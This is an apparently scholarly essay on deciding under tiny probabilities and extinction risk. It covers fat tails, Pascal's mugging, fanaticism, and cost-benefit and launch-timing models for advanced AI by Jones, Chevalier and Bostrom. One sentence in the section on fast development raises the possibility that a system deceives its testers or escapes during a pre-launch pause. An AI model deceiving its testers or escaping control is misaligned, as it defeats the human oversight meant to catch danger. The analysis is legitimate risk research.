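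Now suppose the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve. If economists know how wide the curve is, severe collapses are so improbable that the expected value of an extra unit is finite. But economists have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations, and it might be larger than they think. Averaging over all the possible widths produces a distribution with a fat tail, in which extreme outcomes become rarer only slowly as they get worse. If y is the logarithm of consumption and f(y) its probability density, the expected value of an extra unit is:

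E = ∫ e^(−αy) f(y) dy

As y falls towards minus infinity, e^(−αy) grows exponentially, while f(y) shrinks only like a power of |y|, such as 1/|y|⁵⁰. However large the exponent, the product eventually grows without limit, so the integral is infinite. More observations raise the exponent, but the integral stays infinite. Taken literally, this result means that people today should sacrifice almost anything to guarantee one extra unit of consumption in the future. The theorem is strictly about the value of an extra unit, not the total loss, but when α is above 1 the same tail also makes expected utility minus infinity.

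Weitzman himself removed the infinity by setting a floor under consumption. He derived the floor from what a society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction, a counterpart of the value of a statistical life. If α is 2 and this value is 100 times consumption per person, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption; if it is 1,000 times, the floor is about 0.1%. The expected value of an extra unit of consumption is then finite, but it grows without limit as the value placed on avoiding destruction rises, and nobody knows what that value is.

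### Nordhaus's reply

The economist William Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that a fat tail is not enough to produce an infinite loss. The table shows why, with invented numbers. It sets the badness of a collapse to a share c of today's consumption at 1/c², which corresponds to an α of 3. With all three tails, a fall to a tenth of today's consumption has a probability of one in 1,000. Each further tenfold fall is 200 times less likely than the one before with the fat tail, and 50 times less likely with the very fat tail. With the thin tail, the next fall is 1,000 times less likely, the one after that 100,000 times, and so on. The last three columns multiply each probability by the badness.

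| Consumption falls to | Badness | Thin tail | Fat tail | Very fat tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1/100 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| 1/1,000 | 1 million | 0.00001 | 0.025 | 0.4 |
| 1/10,000 | 100 million | 0.0000000001 | 0.0125 | 0.8 |
| Total, with all further rows | | about 0.11 | 0.2 | Infinite |

Badness grows a hundredfold with each row, so the total is finite only if the probability falls by a factor of more than 100 each time. More generally, Nordhaus shows that if the probability density of consumption near zero is proportional to c^k, expected utility is finite when the risk-aversion parameter α is less than k + 2, and the expected value of an extra unit of consumption is finite when α is less than k + 1. An infinite result therefore requires a very fat tail or very strong risk aversion.

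Weitzman's own tail is fatter than any in the table. It applies to the logarithm of consumption, so the probability eventually hardly falls at all from one row to the next. Nordhaus sees little reason to think this distribution is right. He examined falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and estimated how quickly the worst falls become rarer as they get larger. At a typical estimate, α would have to be at least 4 for Weitzman's result to hold, which implies more risk aversion than people normally seem to have. This is useful evidence about wars and depressions, but none of those disasters destroyed the world economy, let alone humanity. Weitzman argued that we can learn little about such extremes from past experience.

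Nordhaus also objects to Weitzman's assumption that badness has no limit as consumption approaches zero. Suppose $10 trillion would deflect an asteroid that might destroy everything. Under that assumption, society should pay even if the chance of a collision were one in 10^1,000,000. Nordhaus thinks it more realistic to treat near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad.

Limiting how bad an outcome can be makes every total in the table finite, but the total can still depend heavily on the limit. If the worst possible outcome is a fall to a thousandth of today's consumption, the very fat tail gives an expected loss of about 0.7. If it is a fall to a millionth, the expected loss is about 6.4, nine times as much. With the fat tail, the same change raises the expected loss only from about 0.18 to 0.20. Nordhaus therefore has a good answer to the problem of infinite expected loss,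 but Weitzman is right that the finite figure may depend mostly on where the analyst sets the limit.

Nordhaus also points out that the theorem doesn't take policies into account. If nobody could prevent the worst asteroid strikes, those strikes would make no difference to the choice between policies, however bad they were. This is less reassuring about AI, because not building AI would prevent any catastrophe that only AI could cause. Nordhaus concludes that climate change probably doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, but he lists "robotic enslavement" among the other unlikely disasters that deserve attention.

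### A mugger without a gun

A stranger can create the same problem by making a large enough promise. In *Pascal's mugging*, a dialogue by Bostrom (2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger claims to have magical powers and promises to repay him in extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance of repayment at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days, which makes the expected gain 100 days against a loss of one, and Pascal hands over the wallet. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had named the problem earlier.

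This calculation, unlike Pascal's wager, involves no infinite values, but it does need the probability to stay the same as the promise grows. Earlier in the dialogue, Pascal gives the mugger a one in 1,000 chance of repaying the wallet's contents tenfold, but a much lower chance of repaying them 2,000-fold, because he doubts that the mugger has so much money. If doubling a promise always more than halved its credibility, bigger promises would never help the mugger. Pascal loses his wallet because he gives the same probability to every promise, however large.

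This defence is harder to use when the large number doesn't come from a suspicious stranger. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a man in a pub asks for a pint and justifies the request with plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and the tiny but realistic chance that an everyday act could affect it.

Someone who accepts such bargains is committed to fanaticism, the view that even a tiny chance of a large enough good can outweigh any certain good, and likewise for harms. Expected-value reasoning leads to fanaticism whenever value has no upper limit. For example, a one-in-a-trillion chance of a prize worth more than a trillion has a higher expected value than a certain good worth 1.

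### Fifty thousand trades with the devil

Fanaticism sounds absurd, but the alternatives are also hard to accept. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, by the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas (2023), includes a story in which you are dying and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then one that gives 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%, so each looks well worth making. After 50,000 trades, you die that night with a ticket that had less than a one in 10²¹ chance of giving you 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years.

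Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value gambles has at least one of three implications. The first is that the whole series of trades is worth making, which is fanaticism, or "recklessness" in their terms. The second, which they call timidity, is that at some point no increase in the prize, however large, could justify a tiny fall in its probability. The third is that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first, which violates transitivity.

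The same problem arises for harms, which matter more than gains in assessing extinction risk. A fanatic would accept the certainty of a terrible famine to avoid a one in a trillion chance of a sufficiently large catastrophe. A timid person will sometimes choose the risk of a vastly worse disaster because it is very slightly less likely. Beckstead and Thomas find both attitudes about as implausible for harms as for gains.

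### Limits on value

The simplest way to reject fanaticism is to limit how good or bad anything can be, as Nordhaus did for collapses in consumption. Pascal could then refuse the mugger, because 1,000 quadrillion happy days would not be much better than a million.

If there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be, disasters near that limit count as almost equally bad, which can lead to strange choices. Suppose that losing 99% of humanity is already 99.5% as bad as anything can be. A government that had to choose between a 10.1% chance of that loss and a 10% chance of extinction would choose the risk of extinction, even though the survivors of the smaller disaster could have rebuilt. Beckstead and Thomas also doubt that a year of suffering is less bad because there have been many others.

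A limit on the universe's total value also makes the value of our actions depend on distant events. If billions of people had lived excellent lives in a remote galaxy long ago, the universe might already be close to the limit. Ending extreme poverty on Earth would then add almost nothing, which seems absurd.

Beckstead and Thomas also give an argument that doesn't rely on intuitions about the whole universe. In their example, a machine has a 10% chance of being switched on, and it saves 1,000 people if it is. Engineers can redesign it so that, when it is on, it has a 99% chance of saving 10,000 people and otherwise saves 999. This looks like a great improvement. The next design saves 100,000 people or 998, with the same probabilities, and after 1,000 such steps the machine saves 10¹⁰⁰³ people or nobody. Anyone who thinks no number of lives could make up for the drop from a 10% to a 9.9% chance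 of saving anyone must reject at least one of these steps, even though each risks only one more life for a very probable tenfold increase in the number saved.

Limiting the size of the possible loss has little effect on the assessment of AI unless the limit is fairly low. If the worst possible loss were a million units and the benefit of a technology were 20 units, the break-even probability would still be only about 0.002%.

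### Ignoring tiny probabilities

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. People seem to do something like this when they cross a street. But it is hard to choose a threshold, and the rule's results also depend on how finely someone describes the outcomes. A 50% chance of ten happy years is well above any sensible threshold, but those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold. If we ignored all of them, we would give the ten years no value.

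Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, which ranks each option's outcomes from worst to best and ignores both extremes except to break ties. If the threshold is one in a million, an analyst ignores the worst outcomes up to a combined probability of one in a million. This solves the problem of description, but it can still go wrong when many people apply the rule separately. Suppose 10 million laboratories each run an experiment with an independent one in two million chance of killing everyone. Each laboratory can ignore its own risk, but the experiments together have a 99.3% chance of killing everyone. A regulator would have to apply the threshold to the combined risk, and would need to decide which experiments to combine.

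### Pettigrew and the miserable future

Another possible escape is to build a person's attitude to risk into the calculation. The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory does this by changing the weights on outcomes according to how they rank. The weight on an outcome is:

r(chance of doing at least this well) − r(chance of doing better)

If r(x) = x, the weights are the ordinary probabilities. A risk-averse person might use r(x) = x^1.5, which gives more weight to bad outcomes. For the technology worth +20 if it goes well and −100 if it causes a catastrophe, with a 10% chance of catastrophe, the weight on the catastrophe rises from 10% to about 14.6%, and the value of building falls from 8 to about 2.5. The break-even probability of catastrophe drops from 16.7% to 11.4%.

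Buchak's theory doesn't avoid fanaticism. With this r, a one in a million chance of a prize gets a weight of one in a billion, but a large enough prize makes up for that. A one in a million chance of the worst outcome gets about 1.5 times its ordinary weight, so risk aversion makes remote catastrophes matter more.

Risk aversion can also favour extinction. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2022) applied Buchak's theory to four possible futures in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* He measured their value in years of extremely happy human life, with a year of equally intense misery counting as −1.

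| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long but mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | Almost 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

Pettigrew compares a charity that lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100,000 with another that raises it by the same amount, by bringing about a peaceful end to humanity. Either way, the chances of the other three futures change in proportion. The happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one, so an ordinary expected-utility calculation favours preventing extinction, with a gain of about a billion years of extremely happy life.

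With r(x) = x^1.5, the happy future's weight shrinks to about one in 32 million, while the miserable future's grows to about one in 6.7 million. The miserable future now counts nearly five times as much as the happy one, and extinction would avoid it, so the calculation favours the second charity. This level of risk aversion isn't extreme. Someone with the same attitude would value a 50% chance of 100 happy days about as highly as 35 happy days for certain, even though the gamble averages 50.

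Pettigrew found that the result holds whatever the initial probability of extinction, but it reverses if art, knowledge and other achievements make the happy future more than about 2.5 times as valuable as its pleasures alone would make it. It can also reverse if the charities spend enough of their money on improving the future instead of changing the chance of extinction. He remains agnostic about the conclusion and expects many readers to treat it as a reason to reject one of the premises. The result does undermine the common assumption that caution must favour survival, because extinction is not the worst outcome in his model. A risk-averse opponent of AI must therefore consider both whether AI might kill everyone and whether it makes a long and miserable future more or less likely.

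Being uncertain about which theory is right doesn't easily avoid fanaticism either. Beckstead and Thomas argue that if you weigh rival theories by their expected utility and give any credence to a fanatical one, your choices will be fanatical too.

### The black hole challenge

If a catastrophe is bad enough, it can seem to justify unlimited spending on preventing it. Munthe calls this the black hole challenge, because each such risk could absorb all the time and money available for anything else. Drug regulators normally stop investigating at some point because patients need a decision, and nobody has to prove that they stopped at exactly the right moment. When the possible harm is the end of everything valuable, it is hard to explain why reaching a decision should ever matter more than another year of research.

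In 2015 Munthe asked why people who stress existential risks don't all attend mass, as Pascal's wager would recommend. Häggström replied that religions disagree about how to escape damnation, and that their claims have much weaker support than claims about the main existential risks. Munthe answered that people can imagine just as many conflicting catastrophes, and that any minimum standard of evidence would be arbitrary. But if the loss is finite, Häggström doesn't need a minimum standard, because a danger a million times less likely than another equally bad one can be given a millionth of the weight.

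Munthe offers two ways to limit the spending. One is to look for an option that is "good enough". A society might have ten options for a new technology, from using it at once to never using it, with increasing amounts of research in between. If the sixth is good enough, choosing less research would be irresponsible, and choosing more would be much harder to justify. Munthe thinks the standard must be absolute, because a large enough harm would still override a compromise between the available options. He doesn't say what the standard should be.

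His other answer, which he slightly prefers, is practical. People are reluctant to begin vague, endless projects, and once they have begun, they keep finding reasons to continue. He therefore proposes that people decide before starting at what points they will stop or withdraw. These points can be somewhat arbitrary as long as they work reasonably well. This is sensible advice for a research programme, but it doesn't show whether the budget should be $1 billion or $1 trillion.

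Expected-value reasoning does limit spending, because extra money is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk enough. At $10 million per life, extinction would cost $80 quadrillion, so another $1 billion has to lower its probability by at least one in 80 million. Once the best projects have funding, the next ones may not achieve that. If the calculation includes 10¹⁶ future people at the same value per life, a reduction of one in 100 trillion is enough, and hardly anyone could tell whether a project had achieved it. The black hole challenge is therefore much more serious for someone who gives future people full weight.

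### Whether AI is a Pascalian risk

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price considers the objection that worrying about AI is like paying Pascal's mugger. He accepts that a rule requiring us to guard against every imaginable disaster could forbid almost anything, but replies that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". Häggström puts the current risk at more than 10%. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who is less worried, has said he would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from AI, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. A 2% chance of killing eight billion people gives 160 million expected deaths, a risk we can take seriously without a special theory of tiny probabilities.

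This is a good reply to people who call concern about AI Pascalian merely because the stakes are large. It doesn't show that the estimates are right, and someone who puts the risk at one in a trillion can still make the objection. Even one in a million is not especially small by safety engineering standards. Price suggests the rate of serious accidents on commercial flights, about one in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper bound on an acceptable risk to the whole species.

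The probability that one person's act prevents a catastrophe can be tiny even if the catastrophe is likely. Suppose there is a 10% chance of extinction from AI, and a researcher's career would lower it by one in a billion. The expected benefit is eight lives, but the researcher will almost certainly make no difference to whether humanity survives. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares such work to voting, which few people consider a Pascal's mugging even though one ballot is also very unlikely to decide the result.

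The comparison works when small contributions add up. If a million researchers each lowered the risk by one in a billion, together they would lower it by 0.1 percentage points, for an expected benefit of eight million lives. A government deciding whether to fund them all would be weighing a probability of ordinary size. Payments to the mugger don't add up, because they all depend on the same improbable claim that he has magical powers. If that claim is false, a million payments achieve nothing. AI safety projects could resemble either case. Small improvements to a useful method can add up as votes do, but a thousand projects that all depend on one far-fetched theory are more like payments to the mugger.

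Tiny probabilities can also matter when a developer decides how safe a technology must be before building it. Suppose a technology would save a billion lives if it worked and end humanity if it failed. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, the break-even probability of catastrophe is about 11%. Counting 10¹⁶ future people, it is about one in 10 million. At a 20% risk, building the technology has a negative expected value on either count. If the developer reduced the risk to one in 100,000, the expected value would be strongly positive on the first count but still negative on the second.

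That gap shrinks if the technology would also protect future people. If it would lower the risk of extinction from other causes by one percentage point, the expected benefit includes 10¹⁴ future lives, and the break-even probability rises to about 1%. Because the risk and the benefit both involve extinction, the number of future people largely cancels out, and the decision depends on comparing two probabilities that are not very small.

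## Cost-benefit analyses of advanced AI and why they disagree

Economists and philosophers have applied cost-benefit reasoning to advanced AI and reached very different results. According to one model, a country should spend about a sixth of its income on safety to reduce a 1% risk of extinction. According to another, launching superintelligence today would raise people's life expectancy even if it had a 96% chance of killing everyone.

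The results differ partly because some models are about how much to spend on safety, others about whether to build advanced AI, and others about when to launch it. The models also rest on different assumptions about how long people could live, how much extra wealth is worth, and whether people who don't exist yet should count.

### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that someone will build advanced AI anyway and asks how much a society should pay to make it safer. In the model, a typical person divides income between consumption and safety. The person should keep spending on safety until another dollar of it is worth no more than another dollar of consumption. At that point:

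safety spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests 0.01 as a cautious figure and takes the risk to be 1% over the next two decades. US agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million, and the average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a life is worth about 180 years of consumption. Multiplying the three gives:

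0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

The answer isn't tiny, mainly because people place a high value on their lives. Each person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than the US produces per person in a year. Jones also points to the COVID pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

Jones's full model allows for diminishing returns to safety spending. In the baseline case, spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Jones calculates that society should spend 15.8% of GDP on safety in each of the ten years before the danger arrives, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

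Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs, including a risk anywhere between 0 and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, although it was zero in a third of the simulations. None of these results gives weight to future generations. Jones notes that Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley have also argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify spending large sums to prevent catastrophes without counting people not yet born.

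### Ten years of costs

The 15.8% figure fails a simple check, because the programme would cost more than twice what it is worth by Jones's own value of life. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP, or about $88,000 per person, since Jones's model treats GDP and consumption as equal. In return, each person's risk of death falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at Jones's value of $10 million per life.

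The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. Safety spending in the model continues for ten years, but the equation measures the value of life in single years of consumption, which makes the benefit look ten times too large compared with the cost. The table compares the results in Jones's March 2025 draft with those from the same equation when both sides use ten-year periods.

| Change from the baseline | Jones's result, % of GDP a year | With matching units |
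|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 0 |
| Risk of 2% instead of 1% | 23.2 | 0 |
| 80% of the risk removable instead of 50% | 20.8 | 0 |
| Life worth $15 million instead of $10 million | 20.2 | 0 |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5 | 2.7 |

With matching units, the first dollar of safety spending in the baseline case buys about 42 cents of benefit. Spending is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.4%. At a risk of 5%, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the best amount to spend is about 8% of GDP a year. At a risk of 10%, it is 15.8%, the figure Jones gives for a risk of 1%. The simpler calculation needs a similar correction. Its 1.8% is a share of one year's consumption, so spread over ten years it is 0.18% a year.

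Jones's broader conclusion that societies should spend large sums on AI safety therefore holds for someone who accepts the researchers' median estimate. For someone who puts the risk at 1%, it depends on finding cheaper ways to reduce the risk than the model assumes, and some probably exist. Per person, a project that used 0.1% of one year's consumption to lower the risk from 1% to 0.99% would cost $56 and be worth $1,000.

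### What governments pay to stop asteroids

*Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025) accepts Jones's main conclusion but doubts that governments will act on it, because they spend so little on asteroid defence. The US set up a planetary defence office in the mid-2010s, and in 2022 its DART spacecraft changed the path of a harmless asteroid. Chevalier guesses that such work has halved the danger, lowering the chance that an asteroid wipes out the US population within ten years by about 1.2 in 100,000. With 340 million Americans, that saves about 4,000 lives on average. The work cost at most $3 billion, or about $0.75 million per life. Jones's corresponding figure is $7.5 million, because people will have fewer years left to lose when the danger arrives in ten years.

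This comparison doesn't prove that Americans value their lives at only $0.75 million when extinction is at stake. A shopper who buys a coat for $50 might have been willing to pay $500. Chevalier's inference holds only if spending more would have kept saving lives at the same price, and Chevalier acknowledges that it might not have.

The comparison with the pandemic is better evidence about incentives. People who stayed at home during the pandemic mainly protected themselves, and a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. A country that prevents extinction protects everyone, including countries that paid nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a $100 billion safety programme would lower the risk of extinction by one in 100,000. At $10 million per life, the programme is worth $34 billion to Americans, so the US would not pay for it alone. If we value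 everyone else's life at $2 million, it is worth another $154 billion to the rest of the world.

Chevalier expects this problem to be worse for AI than for asteroids. If the US slowed its own AI development, countries more eager for the economic benefits might take more risks. Voters would also find it hard to tell whether their government was spending enough, because experts disagree so much about the probability of disaster.

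### Growth against extinction

In a 2024 paper, Jones asked how large a one-time risk of killing everyone would be worth taking to build advanced AI that raised economic growth to 10% a year. The answer depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra wealth falls as people get richer. Jones also found that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI lowers death rates.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose AI either kills everyone immediately or makes everyone permanently richer. Jones values a life with 40 years left at 180 years of consumption, so each year of life is worth 4.5 years of consumption. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth taking, without discounting. As in Weitzman's formula, α measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls.

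| If AI succeeds | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption rises tenfold | 34% | 17% | 10% |
| Consumption rises a thousandfold | 61% | 18% | 10% |
| Consumption rises tenfold and people live twice as long | 67% | 58% | 55% |

When α is 2, a year of life is worth 4.5 today and can never be worth more than 5.5, however rich people become. No amount of wealth can then justify a risk above 1 − 4.5/5.5, or about 18%. Longer lives have a much larger effect than greater wealth because they add whole years instead of making each year slightly better. When α is 1, the value of a year has no upper limit, so enough wealth could justify almost any risk.

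Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a more cautious conclusion. They compare scenarios that range from extraordinary growth under a benevolent AI to extinction, either as soon as AI takes over or later. They find that a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to reduce the risk. If nobody could eliminate it, the planner might prefer not to build AI that can do all human work. This result changes only if the value of a year of life can grow without limit, and even then the planner would pay heavily for safety.

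Their conclusion is stricter than the table, where even the cautious columns allow risks of 10% or more. But the table covers only people alive today and assumes that without AI their consumption would stay at its present level. Economies would probably keep growing anyway, so much of the benefit of AI would be that people become rich sooner, whereas extinction would also take away the lives of everyone who would have come later.

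### From 40 years to 1,400

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers longer lives instead of economic growth. People alive today can expect to live about 40 more years on average. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence would develop treatments that give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, a person would live another 1,400 years on average. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when:

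(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because people will also die if superintelligence is never launched, currently at a rate of about 170,000 a day.

The 97% figure depends almost entirely on the assumed 1,400 years of remaining life. Bostrom also considers a case in which AI raises remaining life expectancy to only 60 years, which lowers the limit to 1 − 40/60, or 33%. The table shows how the limit changes with other assumptions.

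| Assumption about life after a successful launch | Highest risk at which launching is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% |
| 1,400 years, with future years discounted at 3% a year | 44% |
| 1,400 years, but people value this only twice as much as 40 | 50% |
| 60 years | 33% |
| 60 years, each twice as good as a year now | 67% |

Discounting has such a large effect because most of the 1,400 years are far in the future. At 3% a year, the 1,400 years are worth about 33 undiscounted years, while the ordinary 40 years are worth about 18. People may also care less about their thousandth year than their fiftieth. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them immediately.

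### When to launch

Bostrom also lets people wait while research steadily lowers the risk. People who wait face a smaller risk at launch, but more of them die before it happens. If m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, m₁ the rate after a successful launch, p₀ the initial risk and r the rate at which research reduces it, life expectancy with a launch after t years is:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

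The part before the plus sign is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The rest is the chance of surviving until the launch, multiplied by the chance that it goes well and the 1,400 years that follow. Life expectancy is highest if people wait until the risk has fallen to:

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

Bostrom sets the annual death rate at 1/40 before launch (m₀) and 1/1,400 after a successful launch (m₁). If research lowers the risk by 10% a year, people should launch when it reaches about 19%. That takes eight months if the risk starts at 20%, and a little over nine years if it starts at 50%. At 19%, another year of research would lower the risk by nearly two percentage points, but about 2.5% of people would die that year, and most of them would have survived the launch.

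If research halved the risk each year, waiting would achieve much more, and people should wait until the risk fell to about 3.4%. Starting from 50%, this would take only about four years. Very slow research also favours an early launch, because waiting would barely lower the risk. Delays are longest when the initial risk is high and progress is slow but still useful.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes tables of the best delay under different assumptions. In the selection below, each row adds one assumption to those above it.

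| Assumptions | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years | No delay |
| Future years discounted at 3% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | No delay | 6.7 years | No delay |
| Extra years of life matter less and less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

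In the last column, the advice changes from launching immediately to waiting a generation and back, even though the danger and the speed of research stay the same. The advice in the middle column varies much less.

If treatments developed without superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy from 40 to 100 years, fewer people would die during the wait, and the best delay in the basic model, with a 20% risk falling by 10% a year, would grow from eight months to between eight and nine years. Bostrom agrees that such a breakthrough would favour waiting, but expects it to take a long time to affect death rates worldwide.

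### Fast to the harbour

Research on a finished system would probably be more productive than research on its weaker predecessors. Bostrom therefore models the risk as falling at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months after the system exists, then 25% a year for another year, and more slowly after that. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause is 1.3 years, which roughly halves it. If the risk starts at 50%, the best pause in one scenario is also 1.3 years, which leaves a risk of about 26% at launch.

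Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning develop the system quickly, then pause briefly before full deployment. He prefers a pause by a company ahead of its rivals, because that pause ends on its own when they catch up. A government moratorium might move AI work into the military or become permanent, and an international ban could require oppressive enforcement. He adds that the models don't support any particular policy by themselves.

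The advice to hurry depends on the assumption that research speeds up greatly once the system exists. If the system could deceive its testers or escape during those months, it would pose a danger that the model leaves out. The model also assumes that someone can hold back a finished system for a year or more, which neither rival in Tan's race could safely do.

### People who do not exist yet

Bostrom's calculations use a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is better or worse only if it benefits or harms people who exist anyway. An impersonal view also counts the people who will never live if humanity dies out. Bostrom left the impersonal analysis for later and says he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth.

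Suppose instead that all that matters is whether humanity survives. Deaths from old age are then no longer a reason to hurry, because new generations replace the old. If other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, the best time to launch is when the risk from launching has fallen to 0.001/(0.001 + r), where r is the continuous annual rate at which research lowers that risk. If research lowers it by 10% a year, this threshold is about 0.9%. Starting from a 20% risk, the best wait is about 29 years instead of eight months.

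A smaller concern for the future also makes a large difference. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran the basic model for people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy to protect future generations. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the optimal launch date moves from eight months to 11 years away. Life expectancy drops from 1,120 years to about 1,008, and the risk of extinction at launch drops from about 19% to 6%. Someone with a person-affecting view can accept this delay, since many existing people want humanity to continue.

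Another commenter objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality, and that we might not be here if they had. Bostrom replied that it is still useful to work out what one moral view implies, since that view might carry some weight within a more complicated one. He also argued that governments behave more as if they wanted to benefit their current citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live.

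That is probably true of governments, but caring less about future people is very different from not caring about them at all. The commenter's calculation shows that even modest concern for them overturns the advice to launch within months.

### Where the models agree

Some of the conflict between these papers disappears once we separate the question of whether to launch from the question of how much to spend on safety. Someone could follow Bostrom's advice to launch at a 19% risk and still want to spend far more on safety. In Bostrom's simple model, lowering the risk by one percentage point adds 14 years to everyone's life expectancy. In Jones's model, the same reduction is worth 1.8 years of consumption. A longer expected life makes people more willing to launch and to pay for safety, because they gain more from a successful launch.

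The disagreement about whether to build AI at all is harder to resolve. If AI mainly makes people richer, and extra wealth soon adds little to their well-being, only fairly small risks are worth taking. If AI lets existing people live for centuries, even very large risks can be worth taking for them. If future generations also count, and would eventually get similar benefits from a slower and safer approach, most of the case for taking a large risk disappears. Better estimates of the probability of catastrophe would not settle which of these calculations a government should use.

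### Killing 97% to save 3%

Some objections would remain even if everybody agreed on the inputs. Bostrom writes in a footnote that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that, under the simple model, it would then be worth killing almost 97% of people to give the rest a life expectancy of 1,400 years, because average life expectancy would rise above 40 years. Hardly anyone would think this was permissible.

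The commenter adds that, for anyone who cares about future generations, launching AI with a 97% risk of extinction is even worse than killing 97% of people, because the survivors of the killing could still have descendants.

Bostrom answers that the simple model shows only when launching raises life expectancy, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. The later models take more into account. The commenter replies that these models still justify very large risks. For example, if research lowers the risk by 5% a year, the best time to launch under the basic timing model is when the risk is still 32%. The commenter argues that killing 32% of people so that the others could live longer would also be horrifying.

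Bostrom's better answer is that killing a random group of people may be morally different from allowing a technology to develop, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. For example, if a million patients each choose an operation with a 32% risk of death, about 320,000 of them will die, but their surgeons have not done the same thing as someone who kills 320,000 people to benefit the rest. Part of the difference is that the patients chose the risk, so this answer works for AI only if people have some say in whether to take the risk.

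### Consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom's paper, Häggström objects that Bostrom does not address consent. Heart patients decide for themselves whether to have surgery, but a company that launched superintelligence would be deciding for eight billion people. Häggström also doubts the model's assumption about what most people want. He thinks most would find it absurd to be asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000.

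Consent in medicine usually means each patient can refuse. In the earlier paper on AI and the ethics of risking everything, Häggström admits that this cannot work for technologies that affect everyone, because almost no large project could go ahead if every person had a veto. Hansson thinks anything weaker shouldn't be called informed consent, because individuals cannot opt out. Häggström asks instead for democratic approval, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand. The reply to Bostrom sets the minimum at a solid majority of the world's population.

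The best reply is that people have not consented to delay either. A majority that delayed superintelligence for twenty years would also be deciding for patients who might have lived if it had arrived sooner. Bostrom says the calculations can inform the choice whoever makes it, just as a surgeon can explain the odds to a patient without deciding for them.

This reply weakens the claim that only the people who want to launch need permission. But failing to provide a cure is still different from exposing someone to a new danger. A doctor may not give patients an untested drug without asking, even if they will probably die without it. And if calculations like Bostrom's are meant to inform the public's choice, the public has to be able to make one.

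People would also have good reason to disagree about when to launch, because the best time depends on how long they have left to live. Suppose the risk is 50% and research lowers it by 10% a year. In Bostrom's basic model, someone with 10 years left would do best with a launch in about four months, and someone with 60 years left would do best to wait nearly 13 years. Bostrom argues that old, sick and poor people generally have more to gain from an early launch, and that a policy that prioritizes the worst-off should favor launching earlier. A vote would at least reveal this conflict, which an average for the whole population hides.

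### The Faust parameter

In 2023 Scott Aaronson proposed that people state the highest probability of extinction they would accept in exchange for the benefits of advanced AI. He called this number a person's Faust parameter, after the scholar who sells his soul to the devil for knowledge, and set his own at 2%. Häggström declines to name a number but puts his own far below the current level of risk.

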